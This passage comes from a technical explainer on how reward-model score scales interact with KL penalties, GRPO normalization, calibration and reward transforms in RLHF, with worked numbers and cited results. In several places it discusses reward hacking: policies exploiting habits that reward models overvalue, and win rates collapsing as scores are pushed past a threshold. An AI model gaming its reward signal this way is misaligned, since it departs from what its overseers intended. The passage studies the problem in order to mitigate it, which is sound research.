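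a · E[r] − β · KL = a · (E[r] − (β/a) · KL),

where E[r] is the policy's average score. The factor in front does not affect which policy is best. Multiplying the scores by a is therefore equivalent to dividing the KL coefficient by a.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference policy produces them equally often, and β is 1. If one reward model scores the first response one point higher, the ideal policy produces that response with probability σ(1) = 0.73, at a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. If a second reward model ranks the responses the same way but with a gap of 3 points, the probability rises to 0.95 and the divergence to 0.50 nats. Raising β to 3 for the second model gives exactly the same probability and divergence as the first.

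| Score gap | KL coefficient | Probability of the better response | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 nats |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 nats |
| 3 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.11 nats |

When a prompt has many possible responses, a larger scale increases the reward gain both because the unit is smaller and because the policy moves further from the reference. Suppose the reference policy's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Reweighting that distribution by exp(r/β) raises the mean score by s²/β and gives a KL divergence of s²/(2β²). At a β of 1, the mean score rises by 1 point at 0.5 nats when s = 1, and by 4 points at 2 nats when s = 2. If the spreads in Huang and colleagues' experiments differed by the same ratio within prompts as they did overall, moving from the smallest average spread, 1.36, to the largest, 1.91, would nearly double both the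 gain and the divergence.

The KL penalty stops working when the reward gap between two responses is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a response that always beats another. The Bradley-Terry model then requires an infinite gap, and the ideal policy never produces the losing response, however large β is. A small sample can make a preference look unanimous when it isn't. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three independent votes will all favour it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF avoids the problem because reward models underfit their data, which keeps the gaps finite. On this view, underfitting provides some of the regularization that people usually credit to the KL penalty.

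A reported β is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the reward model. Its meaning also depends on the formula. The usual formula multiplies only the KL divergence by β, but *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) also multiplies the reward by 1 − β. A β of 0.05 in that formula corresponds to about 0.053 in the usual one, a negligible difference, but 0.5 corresponds to 1.

### When the scale cancels

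Some training methods remove the scale of the scores before updating the policy. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a group scoring 3, 6, 9 and 18 gets the same advantages as one scoring 1, 2, 3 and 6. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only when the scores are almost equal. With two responses per prompt, only the sign of the score difference affects the advantages, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, so a difference of 0.01 points counts as much as a difference of 10.

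GRPO variants differ in how much of the reward scale they remove. *C-GRPO* subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This removes a factor common to all prompts, but prompts on which the reward model spreads its scores more widely still produce larger updates. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies how the group's standard deviation is handled as the main difference between the three methods. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, so the scale stays in its advantages.

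The optimizer can also cancel the scale. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If all gradients become three times larger, so does the estimate, and the update stays the same. So Gao and colleagues expected that rescaling their reward models would hardly have affected their PPO runs, most of which had no KL penalty. They allowed for slight differences from details of the algorithm. Gradient clipping could cause such differences, because it shrinks gradients above a fixed size before they reach Adam.

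The scale of the scores still trades off against β under Adam. When the loss contains both a reward term and a KL term, tripling the scores triples only the reward term's gradient. Adam rescales the sum of the two gradients, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

| Training setup | Effect of multiplying all scores by a |
|---|---|
| Unnormalized advantages, no KL penalty, plain gradient descent | Updates become a times larger |
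| Unnormalized advantages, no KL penalty, Adam | Almost none |
| Unnormalized advantages, KL penalty | Same as dividing β by a |
| GRPO advantages, KL penalty as a separate loss term | None |
| GRPO advantages, KL penalty subtracted from the score before normalization | Same as dividing β by a |

In GRPO's standard form, where the KL penalty is a separate term, the effect of β no longer depends on the reward model's overall unit, but it does depend on the spread of scores within each group of responses. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation s changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as multiplying β by s. With a nominal β of 0.05, a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points gets an effective β of 0.1 on the raw score scale, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets 0.005. If the policy's responses to a prompt become more alike during training,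 their scores get closer and the effective penalty on that prompt weakens.

*Plan-R1* (2025) trains a model to plan vehicle trajectories, using rewards between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of these rewards is at most 0.5, so GRPO at least doubles every advantage when it divides by the standard deviation. Because β was tuned with this division in place, removing it alone would have let the KL term dominate and hold back the policy. *Plan-R1* therefore divides by a fixed constant instead.

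Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts in training. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that for a 0-or-1 reward, GRPO in effect maximizes 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of the success probability p. The slope of that function is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%, so a small improvement at 1% gets about five times the weight of an equal improvement at 50%. Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before normalization distorts this objective, and training collapsed in the paper's experiments that did this.

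The logged rewards keep their scale even when it cancels in the updates. Suppose two GRPO runs have no KL penalty and use reward models that are identical except that one gives scores three times as large. With the same random seed, the runs would train essentially the same policy, but one raw reward curve would rise three times as far as the other.

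## Calibration: when a score difference can be read as a probability

A reward model is calibrated if its score gaps correctly predict how often people prefer one response to another. Among pairs with a gap of one point, labelers should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. The reward model is overconfident if they prefer it only 60% of the time, and underconfident if they prefer it 85% of the time. Engineers can measure and correct such errors, so calibration is a natural candidate for putting two reward models' scores in the same unit.

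Accuracy differs from calibration because it depends only on which response scores higher. A reward model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly is calibrated if every gap is 0.85 points, which predicts 70%, and badly overconfident if every gap is 3 points, which predicts 95%. A model that gives every response the same score is useless, but it is calibrated because it predicts 50% for every pair and the first response wins half the time when the order is random.

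Calibration is also independent of the zero, because offsets cancel in every gap.

### The reliability plot

The standard calibration check uses comparisons that the reward model did not see in training. An engineer scores both responses in each pair, bins the pairs by the score gap Δ, and computes how often the labelers chose the higher-scoring response in each bin. A reliability plot shows these shares against Δ. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the logistic curve σ(Δ). Points below the curve indicate overconfidence.

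The table shows an invented example with 1,000 pairs. The last column anticipates a correction explained below.

| Score gap | Pairs | Predicted preference | Observed preference | Prediction after dividing gaps by 2.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 73% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 300 | 88% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 200 | 95% | 78% | 78% |
| 4 | 100 | 98% | 85% | 84% |

This reward model ranks 69% of the pairs correctly, and larger score gaps go with stronger preferences, but every prediction is too high. The expected calibration error is the average distance between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Here it is about 15 percentage points. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating reward models, counts every pair in both orders when computing this error. Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, so without the reversed copies the first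 response would win every time.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) used the plot to check the reward models for an early Anthropic assistant. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the logistic curve very closely, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. Bai and colleagues concluded that a given reward would predict human preference at a known rate, but only for people like their labelers, text like the training data, and scores within the range they had checked.

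The result did not hold for the summarization models of Huang and colleagues. Their reward models were more accurate on pairs with larger score gaps, but the accuracies did not follow the curve. Huang and colleagues suspected that the variety of the validation data was the cause. The 1-billion-parameter models ranked 77.1% of pairs correctly in one batch of labels and 50.8%, about chance, in another, so a given score gap is unlikely to correspond to the same probability of a correct ranking in both.

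### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every score gap by one number, the temperature T. In the example, labelers prefer the higher-scoring response 70% of the time when the gap is 2. A 70% preference rate should correspond to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so T = 2/0.847 = 2.36. In practice, engineers choose the T that minimizes the average loss over all held-out pairs. In the example, a single T corrects every bin and reduces the calibration error to less than half a percentage point. Gao and colleagues used the same principle to rescale their reward models after their experiments.

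Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, so it preserves their ranking but rescales the reward curve and changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. At a temperature of 2.36, a rise of 6 points becomes a rise of about 2.5. Keeping the same optimal policy requires dividing β by 2.36 as well, for example from 0.05 to 0.021.

A single temperature can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose that when two scores differ by one point, labelers prefer the higher-scoring response 63% of the time on coding prompts and 83% of the time on requests for advice. With equal numbers of each, the pooled rate is 73%, as predicted. The calibration plot shows no error at that gap, even though the reward model is overconfident on code and underconfident on advice. A run that trains only on coding prompts would use a miscalibrated reward.

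### Measurements from 2026

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration and accuracy of Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where most questions have one correct response among four. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but ranking the models by calibration and by accuracy gave different orders. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small mistake can make an answer wrong in the last two categories, so a model's confidence there is a weaker sign of correctness.

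Two details limit what this result implies for score gaps. Thies and colleagues show that a model can be calibrated for picking the best of several responses but miscalibrated for comparing pairs, or the reverse. Their printed formula also divides each response's score by the sum of the four scores. Bradley-Terry scores need to be exponentiated first; otherwise the probabilities depend on each model's arbitrary zero point, and negative scores can produce negative probabilities. The formula may be shorthand for exponentiated scores.

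*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains models that output a probability for each quality rating. On RewardBench, a Qwen-2.5-32B baseline had a calibration error of 26.72% and an accuracy of 69.56%. One trained version had an error of 10.62% and an accuracy of 81.04%, and another had an error of 5.18% and an accuracy of 90.90%. The calibration errors are for the tiers "bad", "normal" and "good", so they are not comparable with errors in pairwise predictions.

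A predicted probability can also have error bars. In *RewardUQ*, if two responses are 2 points apart and each score is uncertain by half a point, the preference probability lies between σ(1) = 73% and σ(3) = 95%. You can estimate the uncertainty by training several output heads and taking the standard deviation of their scores. But if the heads settle at different zero points, the standard deviation partly reflects those offsets rather than uncertainty about quality. The training loss in *RewardUQ* penalizes the squared sum of each pair's two scores, which pulls the heads toward a common level. Of the design choices *RewardUQ* compares, the underlying model's size and starting weights mattered most.

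### Removing length bias after training

Researchers also use "calibration" to mean removing a known bias from scores. Many reward models favour long responses. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct this without retraining. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on the response's length. They estimate the bias by fitting a smooth curve of average score against length, using a regression that gives nearby lengths more weight. They then subtract the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score.

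Suppose responses of about 500 characters average 1.0 and those of about 2,000 characters average 2.2. If a long response scores 3.0 and a short one scores 2.4, the long one leads by 0.6 points before correcting for length. Subtracting the 1.2-point difference between the averages puts the short one ahead by 0.6.

The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length in the data used for the fit. If longer answers really are better, it removes reward for real quality along with the bias. Huang, Qiu and colleagues therefore offer a setting that subtracts only part of the curve.

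They tested it on 33 Bradley-Terry reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by 3.11 points on average, with a largest gain of 9.22 and a worst loss of about 1. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. They also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for direct preference optimization, with two language models and two reward models:

| Language model and reward model | Original scores | Fixed length penalty | Fitted correction |
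|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.82% | 49.98% | 51.37% |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.00% | 48.41% | 50.49% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.79% | 67.46% | 69.54% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.21% | 66.28% | 70.45% |

The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which suits the method because it too adjusts for length. A simple penalty of 0.001 points per character also produced much of the gain, but its effect depends on the reward model's scale. When Huang, Qiu and colleagues used reward models to rank 184 language models, the penalty had almost no effect on one reward model and made another's ranking much worse. The fitted curve avoids this problem because it is in each reward model's own units.

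Correcting scores for length doesn't change their units, so the corrected scores of two reward models still differ in scale. A corrected score of zero means that a response scored the average for its length in the data used to fit the curve. Refitting the curve on each new batch of a policy's responses would keep the mean corrected score near zero throughout the run, however much the policy improved.

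### A probability as the reward

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied the logistic function to single scores, rather than score differences, from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The resulting probabilities implied that 90% of the answers were correct, but only 47% were. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends an extra calibration step for any system that acts on single scores, such as a safety filter.

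Agnihotri and Kapoor built a reward that is a probability from the start. A 26-billion-parameter judge reads a mathematics problem and an answer, and outputs the probability p that the final answer is correct. They ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results, because the order can bias the judge. They then compute

reward = σ(a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b).

The constants a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 were fit to 1,024 answers of known correctness from other language models. They turn a raw probability of 0.80 into a reward of 0.71. The constants stay fixed during reinforcement learning, and the judge never receives the reference answers.

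Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with Dr. GRPO. Each run had 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and 8 answers per problem, for a total of 25,600 answers. They logged whether each answer was correct so that they could measure calibration on the policy's output as it changed. For comparison, they also trained with the answer key, with random rewards, and with a "softmax judge". The softmax judge uses the same underlying language model and calibration procedure but takes p from the model's ordinary next-token probabilities.

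| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training | Calibration error during training | Mean reward minus true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | | |
| Random | 72.8% | | |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | −0.13 to −0.09 |
| Calibrated decision reward | 76.8% | 0.074 | −0.06 to −0.04 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | | |

The calibrated reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run. Its curve therefore had a meaningful zero and unit, with a mean reward of 0.70 corresponding to an accuracy of about 75%. The policy also did as well as one trained on the answer key.

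Training with the better-calibrated judge did not clearly produce a better policy than training with the softmax judge. The difference was 1.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.1), with only one run per judge. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so there was no useful distinction for the policy to learn. An error that lowers all eight rewards equally also cancels in the advantages. The useful signal comes from the order of answers within mixed groups, and the two judges were closer on that order than on calibration. When only one of the eight answers was correct, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the softmax judge 52.3%.

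Calibration was worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The judge's mean probability was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A change in the base rate could explain much of this error, since 36% of answers were correct in the data used to fit a and b. If the judge's scores are distributed as before among correct answers and among incorrect ones, moving from 36% to 17% multiplies the odds of correctness by 0.36, so a probability of 50% should become 27%. The same effect would make the judge's probabilities too low on the full training set, where correct answers were probably much more common than 36%.

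Calibration can also fail when the kind of task changes. On coding problems, only 74% of the answers that the judge initially rated above 0.9 were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the judge reading code without running it, which can cause it to miss failures on unusual inputs. Refitting the constants on 100 coding examples reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

### Are two calibrated reward models comparable?

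If two reward models both match the logistic curve on comparisons from the same labelers, a one-point gap in either model means that labelers prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. A one-point gain is therefore the same improvement in either run for two responses whose gap each model predicts correctly, but this does not extend to whole reward curves.

Even when reward models are calibrated, their scores can have different zero points. Before Bai and colleagues compared their reward models' accuracy at different score levels, they added an offset to each model's scores so that all the models had the same mean score on the test data. An engineer can remove a constant shared by all of a model's scores by measuring each policy's gain over the same starting policy on the same prompts.

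Two calibrated models can still give the same pair different gaps. In a calibrated model, the average predicted probability for the higher-scoring response equals the model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues' smallest and largest reward models had accuracies of 62.8% and 68.9%. If both were calibrated and each had gaps of a single size, those gaps would be 0.52 points for the smallest model and 0.80 for the largest. A less accurate model must have smaller gaps to stay calibrated, so the same improvement in the policy would raise its reward curve less.

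Averaging score differences across prompts causes a further problem because the logistic function is nonlinear. If a policy gains one point on every prompt, labelers should prefer its responses 73% of the time. If it gains four points on a quarter of the prompts and nothing on the rest, the mean gain is still one point, but the expected win rate is only 62%. Two reward models calibrated to different groups of labelers can also assign different score gaps to any given pair of responses.

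The most serious difficulty is that reinforcement learning moves the policy toward responses that the calibration data hardly covers. If the reference policy's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 1/3, the ideal policy's mean score is 3 points higher, at a KL divergence of 4.5 nats. Half of the ideal policy's responses score above that mean, a level the reference policy exceeds about once in 740 responses. A sample of 10,000 reference responses would contain only about 13 that high, too few for a reliability plot to reveal a problem. Some of Huang and colleagues' runs reached more than ten times that KL divergence.

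Bai and colleagues found that human ratings of their policies improved during training but did not match the preference rates that the reward models predicted. They traced a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the policy's responses. Their reward models could also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar text. In one pair of responses written by people, the reward models strongly preferred a fluent explanation of US presidential elections that contained subtle errors over a better response that admitted to not knowing how the elections work.

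Bai and colleagues proposed collecting new comparisons from the latest policies and retraining the reward model on them. The reward model's accuracy was 74% on comparisons from their original models and 67% on those from the newest policies. Good responses tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated model should be less accurate when score gaps are small, so this drop alone does not show poor calibration.

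Rewards are most comparable when they predict the same checkable event. The two judges in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment both estimate the probability of a correct answer, so their reward curves have the same zero and unit. But the softmax judge underestimated accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points, and the calibrated judge by 4 to 6. For two equally accurate policies, the curves would therefore differ by 3 to 9 points, more than the 1.3-point difference between the trained policies on MATH500.

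## Normalization: what each method repairs and what it leaves

Calibration makes the differences between scores meaningful, but it leaves the zero point arbitrary and requires held-out comparisons. Many training setups use a simpler normalization that subtracts one number from each score and divides the result by another. Both numbers are usually computed from the scores themselves.

Two reward models can differ in offset (global or per-prompt) and scale. They can also differ in shape, which means that one model's scores are a curved function of the other's. Shifting and rescaling the scores cannot remove a difference in shape. If the models rank responses in different orders, no normalization will make them agree.

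### Three reward models and five responses

Suppose reward model A scores five responses to a prompt as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Reward model B's scores are twice A's plus 10, and reward model C's are the squares of A's. To compute z-scores, we subtract each model's mean score from its scores and divide by their standard deviation.

| Response | A | B | C | Z-score under A or B | Z-score under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
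| 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 | −1.41 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 4 | −0.71 | −0.81 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 4 | 18 | 16 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 1.41 | 1.62 |

B is an affine transformation of A, so their z-scores are identical. C's z-scores differ, even though C ranks the responses in the same order and would get the same accuracy on any pairwise preference test.

The difference in shape can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy always produces response 4, while another produces response 5 in 70% of cases and response 1 in the rest. The first policy has the higher average under A (4 against 3.8) but the lower average under C (16 against 17.8). Converting the rewards to z-scores leaves both rankings unchanged, with averages of 0.71 against 0.57 under A and 0.58 against 0.79 under C.

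The next table lists the main methods. In the formulas, r is the raw score, m is a mean, s is a standard deviation, and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt.

| Method | Formula | What it removes | Curve of the normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering on reference answers | r − m | Global offset | Readable; zero is the average reference answer |
| Standardizing on a fixed sample | (r − m) / s | Global offset, overall scale | Readable; the unit is one standard deviation of the sample |
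| Centering penalty | Extra term in the reward model's loss | Most of the global and per-prompt offsets | Readable; zero is the middle of a typical pair |
| Rescaling to soft labels | k · (r − m) | Global offset, overall scale | Readable in logistic units |
| Batch z-scores | (r − m) / s for each batch | Global offset, overall scale | Always averages zero |
| Group normalization | (r − m) / s for each prompt | Per-prompt offset and scale | Always averages zero |
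| Centered log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | Per-prompt offset; flattens high scores | Readable as a log probability |
| Preference As Reward | σ(r − r_ref), averaged over references | Per-prompt offset; flattens both ends | Readable as a predicted win rate |

### Statistics from a fixed sample

Huang and colleagues centered the rewards for human-written summaries on zero, a step taken from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI work they reproduced. They stored the shift as a bias in the output layer. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 assistant, used the same kind of bias to center the rewards for its labelers' demonstrations.

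Centering gives fixed numbers in the training code a stable meaning. For example, the −1 that Huang and colleagues assign to unfinished summaries is one point below the average score of human-written summaries. But two centered curves can still start at different levels. In two of their printed examples, the supervised model's summaries scored 1.76 and 5.33 points below the human-written ones. Another reward model might score them closer together, and its curve would then start nearer to zero for the same policy.

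*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a method that also fixes the scale, by normalizing the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's responses to the training prompts. The stated purpose is to keep the scale consistent during training, since one version of the method collects new labels during the run and periodically retrains the reward model. Without normalization, each retraining could shift the reward curve and change the strength of the KL penalty.

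However, dividing by the overall standard deviation lets arbitrary per-prompt offsets affect the reward scale. The variance of scores over many prompts is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' means. Suppose two reward models both have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt. The first gives every prompt the same mean, so its overall standard deviation is 1. The second has prompt means with a standard deviation of 2, so its overall standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. After normalization, a one-point gap between two responses to the same prompt is still 1 under the first model but shrinks to about 0.45 under the second.

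Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used this normalization to plot runs with different reward models together. They were testing whether reward models trained to resist manipulated text are harder for a policy to exploit. Before training, they scored the initial policy's responses to all the training prompts with each reward model. They then used the mean and standard deviation of those scores, which stayed fixed, to normalize the rewards during training. All their curves therefore start near zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the initial policy's scores. But they judged which policies were better by having a language model compare the responses in pairs.

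Matching the statistics at the start does not keep the curves comparable later. Suppose the starting policy in the earlier example produces only responses 1, 2 and 3, equally often. Standardizing on those three gives A and C each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the policy then learns to produce response 5 every time, A's curve ends at 3.67 and C's at 6.16, for the same behaviour. Real reward models can diverge further, because they may also rank the new responses differently.

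### Centering during reward model training

Instead of correcting the zero afterwards, engineers can add a term to the reward model's loss. TRL, the training library introduced earlier, offers this option:

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r) + λ · (r_c + r_r)².

Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and λ is a small weight. The first term depends only on the difference between the scores and the second only on their sum, so the penalty can move a pair up or down without changing the gap. The penalty is smallest when the two scores sum to zero.

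The pairwise penalty constrains per-prompt offsets too, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Hong and colleagues' penalty on the batch mean constrains only the average over many prompts. A network can satisfy either penalty only approximately, especially on prompts unlike those in its training data. The pairwise penalty also pulls rewards toward zero when the responses to one prompt are all excellent and those to another are all poor, even though the difference in quality is real.

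A similar-looking penalty, the sum of the two squared scores, r_c² + r_r², does affect the scale. It equals half the squared sum plus half the squared difference, so it shrinks the gap as well as centering the pair. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* with a weight of 0.005. At that weight, the loss for a pair that the model can fit perfectly is lowest at a gap of about 3.9 points, whereas the ordinary loss would keep widening the gap. The smaller scores did not protect the policy, which after one pass through the training prompts won none of its comparisons with the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instructions.

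### Rescaling to soft labels

Gao and colleagues compared reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on labels from one 6-billion-parameter gold model. They subtracted the initial policy's average score from each model's scores so that every curve started at zero. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, a step they later considered unnecessary.

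For the scale, they used validation pairs with soft labels. A soft label is the gold model's probability p that the first response is better, where an ordinary label records only the winner. For each trained reward model, they chose the factor k that minimizes the average of

−p · log σ(kΔ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−kΔ),

where Δ is that model's score gap. If the gold model gives a pair a probability of 88% and the trained model's gap is 6 points, the best k for that pair alone is 1/3, because σ(2) = 0.88. Over many pairs, k also depends on accuracy. A reward model that often ranks pairs wrongly gets a smaller k, since large gaps would be costly when it is wrong.

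This method ties the unit of reward to preferences, whereas standardizing only equalizes the spread of the scores. However, it needs a source of preference probabilities, which the gold model supplied directly. With human labelers, an engineer would need either many votes per pair or single votes on a large set of pairs. A single scaling factor per model also cannot correct differences in shape or offsets that vary by prompt.

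Gao and colleagues applied all of this after the experiments, so it changed the plots but not the policies. An engineer can do the same with old logs if the raw scores and the reward model are still available. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Because it uses only the ranking, their best-of-n policies would have been the same even if they had normalized the scores first.

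### Statistics from the current batch

Other methods compute the mean and standard deviation afresh during training. Huang and colleagues describe a function called whitening, which OpenAI's 2019 code applied in two places. For advantages, it subtracts the batch mean and divides by the standard deviation. For rewards, an optional step does the same but then adds the mean back:

whitened reward = (r − m) / s + m.

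When Huang and colleagues used reward whitening, the resulting summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the policies trained with and without whitening performed about equally well.

The formula suggests why whitening may have shortened the summaries. PPO gives each token a small KL penalty as its reward and adds the score only at the last token. In a batch of 50-token summaries that all score 4.5, ignoring the KL penalties, the mean reward per token is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.63. Whitening turns the final 4.5 into 7.09 and every zero into −0.05, so each extra token lowers the total reward by about 0.05. If the scores averaged −4.5, each extra token would raise it by about 0.05 instead. Whitening can thus turn a global offset, which is harmless in the ideal objective, into a length penalty or bonus.

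Subtracting the batch mean before logging also keeps the plotted mean at zero, as in the group-normalized panel described earlier, so a successful run looks like a failed one.

Subtracting a running mean over past batches gives a more confusing curve, which shows roughly how fast the raw reward has been rising rather than how high it is. Suppose each new batch has a weight of 1% in the running mean, so the mean lags about 100 steps behind. While the raw reward rises by 0.01 points per step, it stays about one point above the running mean. When the raw reward levels off, the running mean catches up and the normalized curve falls back to zero, even though the policy has not become worse.

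Both problems disappear if the code logs the raw score before normalization.

### Normalizing within each group

GRPO's group normalization removes per-prompt offsets as well as scale. Fu and colleagues prove that replacing every score r with a · r + b, where a is positive, leaves the advantages unchanged. In their experiments with GRPO, raw scores, scores standardized with running statistics, and scores rescaled to the range from 0 to 1 produced nearly the same reward curves. Standardizing the scores before giving them to GRPO is therefore redundant. Reward models A and B from the earlier example would give the same advantages, but C would still push harder toward the top response.

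*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped the division by the standard deviation to reduce the extra weight it gives to very hard and very easy questions.

Dropping the division can also hurt results. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call external tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, ordinary GRPO averaged 76.33% correctly formatted outputs. Without the division, the figure was 0%, although average accuracy fell only from 30.18% to 29.26%. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but the rewards' different ranges may also have contributed. When answers in a group tie on correctness, the division enlarges the difference in their format rewards. Without it, that difference is at most 1, while correctness rewards in other groups can differ by up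 to 6.

### Bounded transforms

The methods so far shift and stretch scores. A bounded transform bends them, so that very high scores add little. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one from a definition of success. They call a response good if it would beat a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The ideal policy should then multiply each response's original probability by P(good)^(1/β). The standard objective multiplies it by exp(reward/β), so the two agree when the reward is log P(good). Under the Bradley-Terry model this is

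u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With raw scores and β = 1, the objective multiplies the odds in favour of the second by about 10, even though a person would hardly notice the difference and the reward model may not measure it reliably. With the transformed reward, the objective multiplies those odds by only 1.01.

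The reference score has to depend on the prompt. An arbitrary constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels in the ordinary objective, but it would change what the policy learns if the scores then pass through a nonlinear function, because the function changes score differences by an amount that depends on how high the scores are. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the supervised model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they used the scores of variations on "I can't answer that".

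The experiments used small PaLM 2 policies trained with PPO at several KL coefficients. Two judges, a larger reward model and a prompted language model, compared the policies. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the untransformed reward at every KL divergence. Policies trained on it also relied less on two habits that the reward models overvalued, answering in lists and telling people to consult a professional. At matched KL divergence, fewer of their responses had extremely high or very low scores.

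The method helped only when it combined centering with the log-sigmoid. Centering alone performed like the raw scores, as expected, because the shift cancels. The log-sigmoid without centering did worse than the raw scores.

Fu and colleagues propose a related transform, Preference As Reward:

reward = average of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)) over several reference responses.

Each term is the reward model's predicted probability that the new response beats a reference response sampled from the reference policy. A policy identical to the reference policy therefore averages 0.5 under any reward model, and the curve shows a predicted win rate. Unlike the log-sigmoid, which has no lower bound, this reward always lies between 0 and 1. The scale of the reward model's scores still affects it, since tripling every score pushes these probabilities toward 0 or 1.

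Fu and colleagues tested it with Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on the UltraFeedback dataset, filtered to about 33,000 examples. The reward model was about 70% accurate. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The middle column shows results for the policy after one pass through the prompts, and the last column shows results for the checkpoint with the highest win rate on the test prompts.

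| Reward used in PPO | After one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.10% | 70.48% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 69.88% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.00% | 70.55% |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 66.98% | 68.95% |
| Centered log-sigmoid | 47.56% | 72.24% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.81% | 69.43% |

The last column shows little difference between the methods. The final checkpoint under Preference As Reward beat the one selected as best, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. The transform kept the policy good for longer than raw scores did, which makes it less important exactly when training stops, but it did not produce a better policy. When Fu and colleagues doubled the length of training, the transform held up better than min-max rescaling. A single reference response worked about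 as well as ten, while the sigmoid with no reference did much worse, in line with Wang and colleagues' result.

With raw scores, running standardization, clipping and the log-sigmoid, the win rate began to fall once the mean score passed about 6. Preference As Reward and min-max rescaling kept the mean score below that level. The threshold of 6 is specific to this reward model, and adding a constant to the model's scores would shift it. Fu and colleagues also express the limit as a predicted win rate, which adding a constant does not change. Predicted win rates matched the judge's up to about 0.8, and beyond that the actual win rate dropped.

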